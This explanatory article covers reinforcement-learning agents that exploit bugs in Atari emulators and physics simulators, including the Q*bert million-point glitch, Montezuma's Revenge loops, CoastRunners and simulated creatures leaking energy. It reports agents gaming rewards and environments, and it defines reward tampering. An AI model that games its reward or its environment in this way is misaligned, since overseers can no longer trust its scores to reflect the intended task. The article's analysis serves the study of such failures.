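# How game-playing reinforcement learning agents exploit bugs in emulators and physics simulators

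## Games and simulators as training environments, and where their bugs lie

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers mostly train these programs in simulated environments, because a simulated fall damages no equipment and simulations can run far faster than real time. The environment may be an old video game, or a physics simulator that computes a robot's movements from the laws of mechanics. Like all software, these environments contain bugs, and since the 1990s researchers have reported learning programs whose high scores depended on them. One program gained points through a scoring bug in the Atari version of Q*bert. Others gained speed from numerical errors in simulated physics, and programs playing a hide-and-seek game built by OpenAI travelled on top of boxes, which the designers had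 not planned for.

In these cases the code that counted points worked correctly, and the fault lay in the simulated world where the points came from. This separates them from the better-known problem of badly stated goals. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, draws a similar distinction between programs that satisfy the letter of a task but not its purpose and programs that break the intended limits of their training environment. It describes its categories as somewhat overlapping, and in practice one can sort a case only after finding out which piece of the software was at fault.

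### The training loop

The agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, meaning the game or physics simulation and the code that passes observations, actions and rewards back and forth. Training repeats a short cycle in which the environment supplies an observation, such as the current screen image, and the policy maps it to an action, such as moving the joystick left. The environment then moves forward a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number that may be zero or negative. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Over many cycles, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects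 more reward.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that reduces the cycle to two commands. "Reset" puts the environment into a starting state and begins an episode, one play of the game or task from start to end. "Step" takes an action a and uses a transition function T(s, a) to compute the next state s′ from the software's present state s. It then computes the reward with a reward function R(s, a, s′). R does not check whether the states T produces ought to exist, so a programmer can write R correctly and still make a mistake in T.

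*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil et al., 2026) also points out that standard benchmarks run like turn-based games, in which nothing changes until the agent responds. A policy can therefore time an action to any single frame, which lasts a sixtieth of a second, while a person with a joystick cannot.

The return is the total reward over an episode of T steps, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Games often involve chance, and many policies do too, so the same policy can earn different returns on different plays. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode could go, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one policy always scores 100 points, while another has a 10% chance of scoring 1,500 and otherwise scores nothing. Their expected returns are 100 and 150, so maximizing expected return means choosing the second. Many algorithms also discount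 future rewards, multiplying a reward i steps ahead by γ^i for some γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value. The calculation includes only these rewards, not whether a person watching would say that the agent was playing the game.

How an episode ends can change which policy is best. An episode terminates when the game reaches an end state, such as losing the last life or crossing the finish line, and is truncated when a time limit cuts it off. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish counts as truncation, the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and the policy drives more slowly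 to stay on the road.

### The layers of a training environment

A training environment is usually a stack of programs that different people wrote for different purposes, sometimes decades apart. The agent cannot see the boundaries between them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, points out that when an agent stumbles on a programming error in its reward code, the error is, to the agent, "simply how the environment works".

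The lowest layer of an Atari environment is the original game, written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), a typical cartridge held 2 to 4 kilobytes of program code, and the console had 128 bytes of working memory. Their software turned hundreds of these games into training environments, and Javed and colleagues were still training agents on them in 2026. The intended game is the set of rules the original programmers had in mind when they wrote for people holding a joystick. The implemented game is the set of rules the cartridge actually runs. An implementation bug is a place where the two differ, for example because a programmer forgot to check for two events happening on the same frame. The Q*bert scoring bug is the best-known candidate at this layer. Researchers who train an agent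 on a cartridge inherit its bugs without seeing them, and they usually have no design document to compare the game against.

An emulator is software that imitates a console so that the original cartridge's program runs on a modern computer. The Arcade Learning Environment uses an open-source emulator named Stella. A bug in the emulator makes a game behave differently from the way it behaves on real hardware. The Stella project's release news (2024) includes a fix for a corner case in "score mode", a setting for how the console draws the screen. A subtler problem came from the console's hidden state, which some games use to generate random numbers. The environment did not control for this until a release in 2021, so two supposedly identical runs could come out differently. According to the release post for *The Arcade Learning Environment*, version 0.7, the problem affected about 20% of the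 supported games to varying degrees. Telling an emulator's bug from a cartridge's requires running the game on a real console, because the screen alone does not show which is at fault.

Neither the game nor the emulator was made to produce rewards, so a third piece of code, the wrapper, has to extract them. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the wrapper finds the score and detects the end of the game, and the reward is typically the difference in score between one frame and the next. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that someone has to write this code separately for each game because the score is stored in a different place in each game's memory. Even that was impractical for browser games, so OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform with a thousand of them, used a neural network to read the score off the screen.

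A wrapper bug miscounts points, ends episodes at the wrong time or passes on the wrong action, and the maintainers' records hold instances of all three:

- The Arcade Learning Environment's *ChangeLog* notes a fix in April 2014 for a total reward that came out wrong under frame skipping, a setting in which the environment repeats each action for several frames.
- Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), from the organisation that now maintains the software, list repairs to the way episodes of Q*bert ended (2017, a matter apart from its score), to the count of lives in Gravitar (2019) and to the end signal in Chopper Command (2022).
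- As late as May 2026 the same notes correct an error in the continuous joystick controls, where moving down and left triggered the wrong action.

Simulated robots need a physics engine instead of a game cartridge and an emulator. The engine, which is MuJoCo in most of the cases that follow, computes how bodies move and make contact. Real motion is continuous, but the engine calculates it in small time steps. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, which presents a set of robot tasks built on MuJoCo, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) attribute most instabilities to this stepping. Smaller steps are more stable but take more computing time. The *Numerical Methods Primer*, a manual for another engine, DART, warns that large steps make problems more likely, especially with stiff springs.

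A weight bobbing on a frictionless spring shows how a simulator's numerical error can create energy. The simplest method calculates each step by treating the current speed and force as constant for h seconds. If the spring oscillates at ω radians per second, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω². With h = 0.01 and ω = 10, the energy grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps, or one simulated second, the weight has about 2.7 times the energy it started with. MuJoCo's default method and DART's update the speed first and then move the body at the new speed, which keeps the spring's energy within bounds as long as hω stays below 2. A stiff enough spring or a long enough step exceeds that limit, and the method fails too. "Bug" is a slightly loose word for this error, since the engine's developers know about it and accept it in exchange for speed. But it lets the simulated body do something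 a real one could not, and this affects an agent in training the same way a bug would.

Researchers write the task rules that sit on top of the engine: the robot's body, its starting position, the reward formula and the conditions for ending an episode. In the Control Suite, the running task for a two-legged "cheetah" gives a reward of r = max(0, min(v/10, 1)) per step, where v is forward speed in metres per second. A cheetah moving at 5 metres per second receives 0.5, regardless of how it moves. Some mistakes in the task rules affect the reward. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, an announcement of revised robot tasks, describes a bonus for staying "healthy" (within a set range of heights) that the old code gave even when the robot was outside the range, and a contact penalty that was always zero. Other mistakes are in the simulated world rather than the reward formula.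 The same announcement mentions a robot whose right foot had a friction value of 0.9 and whose left foot had 1.9, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) describe a pushing task in which the block was lighter than air, a fault discovered only when version 3 of MuJoCo began to cause problems for users.

Maintenance records of this kind show that faults are common even in environments that hundreds of papers have used, but not whether any agent exploited them. Because agents might exploit such faults, Tassa and colleagues used learning agents as testers. They trained several algorithms on every task and revised the task until they judged the physics stable and "non-exploitable" and at least one agent solved it properly. They note that people had spent more than ten person-years testing the Atari games, but that no human can operate a simulated robot's joints by hand.

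### Bugs, unforeseen rules and poorly chosen scores

Some surprises come from game code that works as its makers intended but was not written for a player who would rather do nothing. In the Atari game Tennis, a rally begins when the server serves, and there is no time limit for serving. Bellemare and colleagues noted that an agent could prolong a match indefinitely by never serving, so their wrapper can cap the number of frames. In their benchmark, doing nothing scored best in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, because an idle player loses no points and the learning agents of the time scored below zero.

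One way to tell a bug from a missing rule is to ask whether the maker, on seeing the behaviour, would correct code that fails to do what its author meant or write a new rule for a situation nobody had considered. The answer is not always clear, and box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek is a borderline case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists simulator bugs separately from reward hacking, its term for exploiting a loophole in the reward function. When a policy does something impossible, the book suggests a more mechanical check, which is to try to reproduce the behaviour with a hand-written policy. This helps to distinguish a fault in the simulator from one in the learning code, but it cannot distinguish a bug from a missing rule, because a hand-written policy can also reproduce behaviour that the rules failed to anticipate, such as standing on the baseline and never serving.

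A reward is correctly computed when it equals what the programmed rule gives for the software's current state, even if that state should not have been reachable. Imagine a game with 20 blank cubes and a counter that adds 25 points whenever the player colours one. The designer expects at most 500 points. A bug in the code that decides when a cube is blank makes one cube turn blank again a second after the player leaves it, and an agent colours that cube a thousand times for 25,000 points. Each reward is still correctly computed, because the cube was blank when the agent coloured it. If an arithmetic error had made the counter add 250 points for a single cube, the reward would have been miscomputed. The definition also excludes rewards that an agent gets by writing a number directly into the counter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward tampering, meaning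 interference with the process that computes the reward.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the software worked as designed, but the score was a poor stand-in for finishing the race. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. They had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Fixing this would require a different score, whereas the cube game could keep its scoring and needed only its cubes repaired. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, an extra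 reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, but by OpenAI's account they were how the game keeps score.

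## Case reports from Atari games: the Q*bert scoring bug and the Montezuma's Revenge key

Q*bert is a 1980s arcade game in which the player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and a level ends once every cube has changed. A spring-shaped enemy named Coily chases the character. According to Pixelated Arcade, the arcade version awards 25 points for bringing a cube to its final colour and 500 for luring Coily off the edge of the pyramid.

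In early 2018, three computer scientists at the University of Freiburg reported an agent that had scored close to a million points in the Atari 2600 version of Q*bert without moving on to the second level. Their paper, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), used eight Atari games to test whether a very simple search method from the 1970s could match a more elaborate one that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017.

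### The search method

The simple method is an evolution strategy, which perturbs a policy's parameters at random, scores each variant by letting it play, and averages the best ones. The policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters. Its input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and it always chose the joystick action with the highest output. Training started from random parameters θ and repeated four steps:

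1. The program drew 798 lists of random numbers, with one number in each list for every parameter. Adding each list to θ, scaled by a fixed step size σ, produced 798 slightly different policies, the offspring.
2. Each offspring played one episode and received the game's own score.
3. The program sorted the offspring by score and kept the best 50.
4. It took a weighted average of the random lists behind those 50 and moved θ in that direction: θ ← θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀), where ε₁ is the list behind the top scorer, ε₂ the list behind the runner-up, and so on.

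The weight at rank j is w_j = (ln 50.5 − ln j) / S, where S is the constant (about 47.6) that makes the weights add up to 1. The top scorer gets 8.2% of the weight, the fiftieth gets 0.02%, and the top ten together get just over half.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the search three times per game, each time on 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current policy while the other 399 played two offspring each, making 798 offspring. They capped episodes at 25,000 steps, which also limits how many points an agent can score from an endless loop. Losing a life did not end an episode, because they wanted the search to be able to find strategies that span several lives.

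Offspring are sorted by score, and only their rank affects the update. The top-ranked offspring gets 8.2% of the weight whether it earns a million points or beats the rest by ten, so a huge payoff from a glitch influences the search no more than a small improvement at the top of the list. The size of the payoff matters only because it ranks every offspring that triggers the glitch above every one that does not. Ten such offspring, or 1.3% of the 798, supply half of the update. Fifty, or 6.3%, fill all the places, and ordinary play has no further influence on the next policy.

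OpenAI's method also ranks the scores but keeps the lower ones. It tries each random list twice, once added to θ and once subtracted, and combines all 798 results into an estimate of which way the score improves. A few offspring that trigger the glitch make up a much smaller part of that estimate. This could be one reason the glitch turned up only under the simple method, though with three runs of each method, chance would explain it just as well.

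### A million points on the first level

In the high-scoring run, the agent finished the first level and then kept jumping from cube to cube, seemingly at random. According to *Back to Basics*, the game did not advance to the second level. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed quickly, reaching nearly a million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why this happened.

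They tested the final policy of each run on 30 episodes. The table shows the mean score and standard deviation for both methods after two hours or a billion frames of training, whichever came first, and after the full ten hours. Each column lists the three runs from best to worst, so the scores in a row may come from different runs.

| | Simple method, short | Simple method, full | OpenAI's method, short | OpenAI's method, full |
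|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 8,275 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle run | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 1,400 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst run | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 1,250 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The policy failed to exploit the bug in 22 of its 30 test episodes and scored low in those, so its mean score of 263,242 doesn't represent a typical episode. Eight episodes of about 970,000 points and 22 of a few thousand would give almost exactly the mean and spread in the table. The mean is still twenty times that of the best policy from OpenAI's method.

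Each of the 30 episodes began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, which shifts the game's internal timing. This was the only source of variation, because the network always produces the same output for the same images. So the glitch seems to depend on timing that the policy could not correct for when the game started at a slightly different moment. Most of the other policies in the table earned the same score in all 30 episodes.

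The simple method found an obscure bug in one game, but it is not a particularly clever player. In 24 comparisons across all eight games, it did significantly better than OpenAI's method in nine and significantly worse in seven. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs of both methods settled on diving to the bottom and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out, without learning to surface for air. The simple method doesn't model how a game works and keeps whatever behavior happens to score.

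### Where the fault lies

The report left open which layer of the software was at fault, and Atari hobbyists took up the question within days. In *Qbert infinite points*, a forum thread that mckafka99 began in 2018, one player who tried and failed to move after completing the level wondered whether the cause was an emulator bug. Another, FujiSkunk, recognised the blinking pyramid from playing the original cartridge. FujiSkunk had never managed to trigger it reliably, but associated it with moving the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was counting and with Coily still being on the board. By early April, a user named gsampson35 had reproduced the glitch on a console and posted a video. The method was to follow the agent's moves, pause for a split second when the level ended, and then jump.

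According to Atari Compendium's page on the game's quirks, the pause makes the same difference on a real cartridge and in the Stella emulator. Without the pause, a red Coily appears and the next round starts normally. The page also notes that a player can leave the glitched pyramid by jumping on the remaining disc at the lower left. If the console and the emulator behave alike, the fault must be in the cartridge's program, and the emulator reproduced it faithfully.

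The most detailed explanation so far comes from a hobbyist, ChildOfCv, who looked into how the game uses its memory and posted about it in July 2020 in *AI beats Qbert in all new way*, a thread that LS650 had opened in 2018. The timer for the end-of-level bonus sits in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions, one for each row of the pyramid that a falling object can occupy. Under some conditions Coily moves two squares at once. ChildOfCv guesses that Coily made such a move from just above the bottom row when the level ended, and landed in a seventh row that does not exist. The game would then have kept writing Coily's horizontal position into the next slot in memory, the timer, which never reached zero, so the level never ended.

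Writing past the end of a list is a common programming error, and in a console with so little working memory, the next byte usually holds something important. The account also fits what FujiSkunk remembered, and it would explain why no enemy is visible during the glitch. But ChildOfCv called it just a theory and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that shows the contents of memory. If it is right, the points probably come from the bonus that the game awards while the timer runs. In that case, the program repeatedly awarded a real bonus, and the wrapper passed each one on correctly.

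Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, commented in the BBC's “AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game”. He did not know the Atari port's code, but said the behavior "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would do the same. His comments give some support for calling it a bug, though he did not write the port, and Pixelated Arcade credits the Atari 2600 version to Dave Hampton. The BBC also reported that no human player was believed to have found the agent's tricks, but players' recollections suggest that people had run into this one before without knowing what it was or how to repeat it.

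### Luring Coily off the pyramid

The Freiburg search also found a solution in which the agent gains points by dying. The agent collects some points and then stops working on the level. It waits until Coily is on an adjacent cube and jumps off the pyramid, and Coily follows it down. According to *Back to Basics*, the agent loses a life, but killing Coily earns enough points for an extra one, so the agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

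On that description, there is no bug. The game is meant to reward players for luring Coily over the edge and to give them extra lives for high scores. The agent would have found a way to trade lives for points that the designers had not considered, much like an agent that refuses to serve in Tennis.

Players of the original cartridge describe the same trick differently. Atari Compendium lists a bug in which a character who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, does not lose a life, which lets a player run the score counter past its maximum without leaving the first pyramid. It lists the Freiburg agent's version as a similar glitch, in which the character jumps left from the left-hand cube just below the top. FujiSkunk also knew the jump and said that the death does not count and that the trick works every time. If the players are right, the agent does not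 regain a lost life, because the game never deducts one. Checking the number of lives on the screen would settle the question. The players have tried the jump themselves, so their account is probably the better one, and the trick belongs with the implementation bugs.

An exploit in the Atari game Road Runner does seem to use the rules as written. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on human supervision of learning agents, describes agents that get themselves killed at a precise moment on the first level, which makes the game replay part of it. They can score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Sending a player back after a death is ordinary game design. The exploit is worthwhile only for an agent that is still bad at the second level, and the paper notes that a human player would never get stuck in it.

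### A key that came back

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through underground chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding skulls and traps. The game was a standard test of exploration for years because points are so rare. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. An agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward about once every 500,000 steps.

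Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, got round this by choosing where the agent starts. They recorded one playthrough, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. It lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points. Then they trained an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that each episode began from a saved moment of the recording:

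1. At first the agent starts close to the end of the recording, where only a few actions separate it from the next reward.
2. From there it plays on by itself, and learns from the game's score.
3. When at least 20% of its attempts equal or beat what the human earned from that point on, the starting point moves a little earlier.
4. This goes on until the agent starts from the real beginning of the game and no longer needs the recording.

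The benefit is easiest to see in a toy problem that Salimans and Chen also tested. An agent walks along a cliff with N positions. At each position, one action leads forward and the other leads over the edge, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that starts at the beginning and acts randomly needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward even once, which is about a million for N = 20. If the agent instead starts at the second-to-last position, and the starting point moves back as it learns, it has only one new action to learn each time. The total number of steps then grows roughly with N², which is 400 for N = 20, ignoring constant factors.

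Training the Montezuma's Revenge agent took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames. The agent scored 74,500, about 4% more than the demonstration and higher than any previously published method. Much of its play followed the demonstration, but it gained points by picking up more diamonds. At one point, enough time had passed for a key to reappear, and the agent used it to take a route that is not in the demonstration.

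OpenAI published the code as *atari-reset* in July 2018, with a description that said the agent was exploiting "a flaw in the emulator". In their paper that December, Salimans and Chen called the same event "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". The agent and the video were the same, but the explanation had changed from a fault in the emulator to intended behaviour in the game.

Later work supports the second description. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, trained agents on the same game, and some of their best policies walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key returns. They state that the key's return is a feature, not a bug, because certain levels need the first room's key more than once, so a player sometimes has to wait for it before advancing. That makes the return hard to explain as an accident of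 emulation. The July description was probably a guess by people who had met an unexpected event in a game they did not know well. By their own account they were novices, and expert players score more than ten times as much without any tool.

Researchers who write that an agent "exploited a bug" have usually seen something surprising and inferred a fault. That inference has held up for the blinking pyramid, with reproductions on a console and a plausible cause, but not for the key. The first published account of the jump with Coily apparently made the opposite mistake and took a fault for a rule. With only the original report, a reader cannot tell these cases apart, which is a reason for caution about the label in general.

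### What the demonstration did not rule out

In Salimans and Chen's method, the human recording only determines where episodes start and what score counts as good enough. The agent gets no reward for resembling the human. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the code, presents this as an advantage because it lets the agent find solutions "that the human demonstrator may not have considered". The returning key is a harmless example. Exploiting a fault that raised the score would also have counted as good enough, because the method compares scores.

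In practice, the agent had limited room to depart from the human's play, because it had to earn as much as the human on every remaining stretch of the game, and the quickest way to do that was often to do what the human did. The resulting policy was also fragile. Salimans and Chen reported a high score of 74,500 from a single game, but the policy averaged only 10,000 points under sticky actions, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25 at every frame. It averaged 8,400 when 1% of its actions were replaced by random ones, although idling for up to 30 steps at the start did little harm. These whole-game scores do not show whether the agent could still use the returning key when its timing was off.

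There was also only one such agent. Salimans and Chen wrote that the cost of training made it impossible to measure how consistent the results were from run to run, and OpenAI's post mentions that some runs never converged. According to jperl's GitHub copy of the code's description, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, the successful run had to be restarted from a saved checkpoint halfway through.

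### Two real bugs in the same game

Montezuma's Revenge has bugs that raise the score, including a previously undocumented one that Mhammedi and Cohan came across. It occurs in the room in the middle of each level where a skull patrols a platform. If the player's character jumps left from the right-hand rope and hits that platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points as though the character had used it. The key in the first room is designed to return after a while, so the agent can fetch it again and repeat the jump for an unlimited score on a single level.

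Their exploration method would have fallen into this loop every time. It runs a population of simultaneous games, each making random moves. Whenever some games reach a dead end, the program replaces them with copies of the highest-scoring surviving game, breaking ties by how unfamiliar the situation is. A game stuck in a loop that earns points soon has the highest score, and its copies would take over the population. Mhammedi and Cohan left the game itself unchanged and wrote a detector that checks every reward by comparing a small patch of the screen with stored images of the middle room and looking for a sudden movement near the rope. If both match, the program treats that game as dead and replaces it with a copy of another.

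*Go-Explore* (2019) reports a different bug, in the treasure room at the end of a level. The game normally moves the player to the next level after a short stay, but after a particular sequence of actions the player remains in the room and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Players call this the treasure room "curse" because the character can never leave. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* describes how to trigger it by hand. On entering, the player keeps pushing against the right-hand side of the room until the music stops, and then does not fall through the floor.

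Go-Explore is a search algorithm that keeps an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that look the same at that size as the same place. In each round it picks a place from the archive, restores the emulator state saved there, and makes random moves for 100 steps. It adds any new places it reaches to the archive. If it reaches a known place with a higher score than before, it replaces the old record and resets the count of how often it has tried that place, which makes it more likely to pick that place again.

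Such a search probably gets caught in the treasure room because each new gem gives a known place a higher score, which returns that place to the front of the queue. The random moves may have helped as well. The algorithm repeats its previous move 95% of the time, so it tends to hold the joystick in one direction for a second or more, and human players trigger the curse by holding one direction. This phase uses no neural network, so random moves and a rule that keeps the higher score were enough to find the bug.

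*Go-Explore* ran this search 100 times. The search finished the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence of moves exploited the curse. The researchers removed all such sequences, then trained neural networks on the rest using Salimans and Chen's backward method. They added random disturbances so that an exact memorized sequence would no longer work. The networks averaged 43,763 points, against 34,900 for a human expert. Because of the filtering, the experiment didn't show whether a network would have learned to use the curse under those disturbances. It might well have, since pushing in one direction until the music stops requires much less precision than the timing of the blinking pyramid.

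A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports a bug that works against the agent. The Arcade Learning Environment could not register a score above one million in this game, so the researchers had to patch it before they could compare their agents with the human record of 1.2 million. This bug miscounts the reward, whereas with the curse and the middle-room jump, the environment correctly counts points that the game should never have awarded.

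### How often it happens

The blinking pyramid and the returning key are single cases, which prove that these exploits can happen but are weak evidence of how often they do. A video is enough to establish a score of a million points in a game that normally yields thousands, without a statistical test. With the settings in the table above, one of three training runs found the pyramid glitch. Treating those three runs as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the underlying rate. The 22 failures in 30 episodes do not narrow this interval, because they measure how reliably one trained policy repeats the glitch, not how often training discovers it.

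The published cases are also not a random sample. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described the bug because it was striking, in a part of their paper about interesting behaviour, and researchers whose agents find nothing odd have no reason to report that. Others may have failed to notice that their agent was exploiting a glitch, if its score was high but believable. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and we can't estimate the size of either bias from case reports.

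Among these reports, only Go-Explore gives a rate, 51 of 57, and that rate also depends on the details of the search. A second version of Go-Explore also tracked which level it was on and favored continuing from the highest level reached. Its runs spent less time on the curse, and their best scores came from finishing many levels. The bug was still in the game and gave 1,000 points per gem, but by then the search could usually continue from somewhere else.

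## Case reports from physics simulators: evolved creatures, a cartwheeling cheetah and flying humanoids

The bugs in Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge appear only under particular conditions, such as an enemy standing in a certain place when a level ends. A physics engine, by contrast, is slightly inaccurate at every step, even when its code works as intended. The errors are usually too small to matter, but since 1994 researchers have described simulated creatures, robots and cars that seemed to gain an advantage by making these errors large. Some probably did, while others used motions that the simulated physics permits.

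### Where the extra energy comes from

The weight on a frictionless spring gains energy because the simplest stepping method, known as explicit Euler, computes its new position and velocity entirely from the old ones. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, h the length of a step and ω the spring's frequency. One step is then:

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values produces two cross terms, −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, which cancel and leave (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²). The growth factor is therefore the same wherever the weight is in its swing. The method follows a straight line where the true motion curves, so it always ends slightly outside the curve.

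With ω = 10 and h = 0.01, the energy gain of 1% per step compounds to about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds. A weight that started one centimetre from rest would then swing almost a metre and a half each way, with nothing pushing it. Halving the time step reduces the energy growth over the same ten seconds to about 150-fold but doubles the computation.

The spring example is only an illustration, because the engines that researchers use for robots have better methods. According to Tassa and colleagues, most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite use MuJoCo's default method, but a few with smooth motion use a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which combines four estimates of the forces within each step. On the same spring, Runge-Kutta would lose about a thousandth of one percent of the energy in ten seconds.

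Contact is harder to compute than a spring because the force changes abruptly, from zero when a foot is just above the floor to enough to push it back out when it is just below. Simulated time advances in steps, so bodies regularly end up overlapping. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of dealing with this in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. MuJoCo treats contact as soft and removes an overlap over several steps. Nvidia's PhysX pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Removing an overlap of 21.5 millimetres in one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

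Zhou and colleagues found the problem in a benchmark where a robot places a can in a basket. In one episode, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step, although the robot was not touching it. This increased its kinetic energy about 12,000-fold. They traced such ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX's distance calculation, which was too coarse for the small pieces that make up a thin basket wall. The engine calculated an overlap of about two centimetres where the can and the wall did not touch, then pushed the two apart to remove it. With the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, all 20 false contacts they checked disappeared.

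They also set the can in its basket at 300 resting positions, with no robot present, and counted how often each engine threw it at least four centimetres at one metre per second or more.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, the benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
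| MuJoCo, default contacts (time constant 20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts (time constant 8 ms) | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Separating overlapping bodies more gently throws the can less often but leaves the bodies inside each other for longer, so adjusting these settings trades one error for another.

The policies in these tests were finished models that were not being trained to use the ejections, which mostly hurt their performance. On five tasks involving thin-walled containers, 40 of the 44 failures of one model, LingBot-VA, contained an ejection. So did 19 of its successes, since a can that flies out sometimes lands back in the basket. Even the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in this way. A fault like this becomes an exploit when training or another search procedure tries many ways of moving and keeps the ones that the fault happens to help.

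### Evolved creatures and "Sims' Law"

Karl Sims, a graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, ran such a search in the early 1990s. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, shows the resulting block creatures swimming, walking, jumping, following a light or competing for a green cube. Virtual genes described each creature's body and the control circuit that drove its joints. The program typically tested 300 creatures for about ten simulated seconds each, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with mutated and recombined copies of those it kept. Sims examined the winners after 50 to 100 generations.

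His simulation was fairly careful. It estimated its own error, shortened its time steps when necessary, and backed up when two blocks sank too far into each other. He still warned that evolving creatures would "inevitably" find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, or even rounding errors. He thought this was an amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily a practical one.

According to a second-hand account, some of the creatures evolved paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them. This worked because of a bug in how the simulation conserved momentum. In reality, the force of the blow and the recoil would cancel within the body. The video's page also points to a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat. Sims gave no rate to support his warning, so "inevitably" is his judgement after watching many runs.

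A tall creature could also cheat without exploiting a bug, earning a high score for speed just by falling over. Sims prevented this by letting each creature collapse into a stable heap before the test began.

In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on ordinary PCs with a commercial engine named MathEngine. They used time steps of 0.05 seconds, longer than Sims typically used. Despite limits on the joint forces, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step size, and numerical errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey began counting the engine's warnings and stopped testing any creature that triggered too many or had already come apart. Other engines they tried also had weaknesses, and they thought evolution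 would almost inevitably expose them.

Taylor and Massey make a weaker claim than Sims. They describe evolution reaching the unstable region, which could happen simply because vigorous creatures score well and vigorous movement strains the engine. They don't say that the explosions scored points. The tricks that did score points in their runs mostly exploited faults in the scoring. Some creatures gave a single push and drifted, and others started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass and counted as travel.

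Tassa and colleagues quoted Sims's warning in 2018 and noted that the phenomenon was sometimes called "Sims' Law". The warning was one reason they tested and revised their tasks with learning agents. They concluded that the physics was non-exploitable, but that applies only to the agents they ran, and a later agent might search more widely. Capping the reward probably helps too. The reward for the suite's running cheetah stops rising at 10 metres per second, so a glitch that produced 50 would earn no more than a good run. The reason Tassa and colleagues give for keeping rewards between 0 and 1, though, is that it makes learning curves easier to read.

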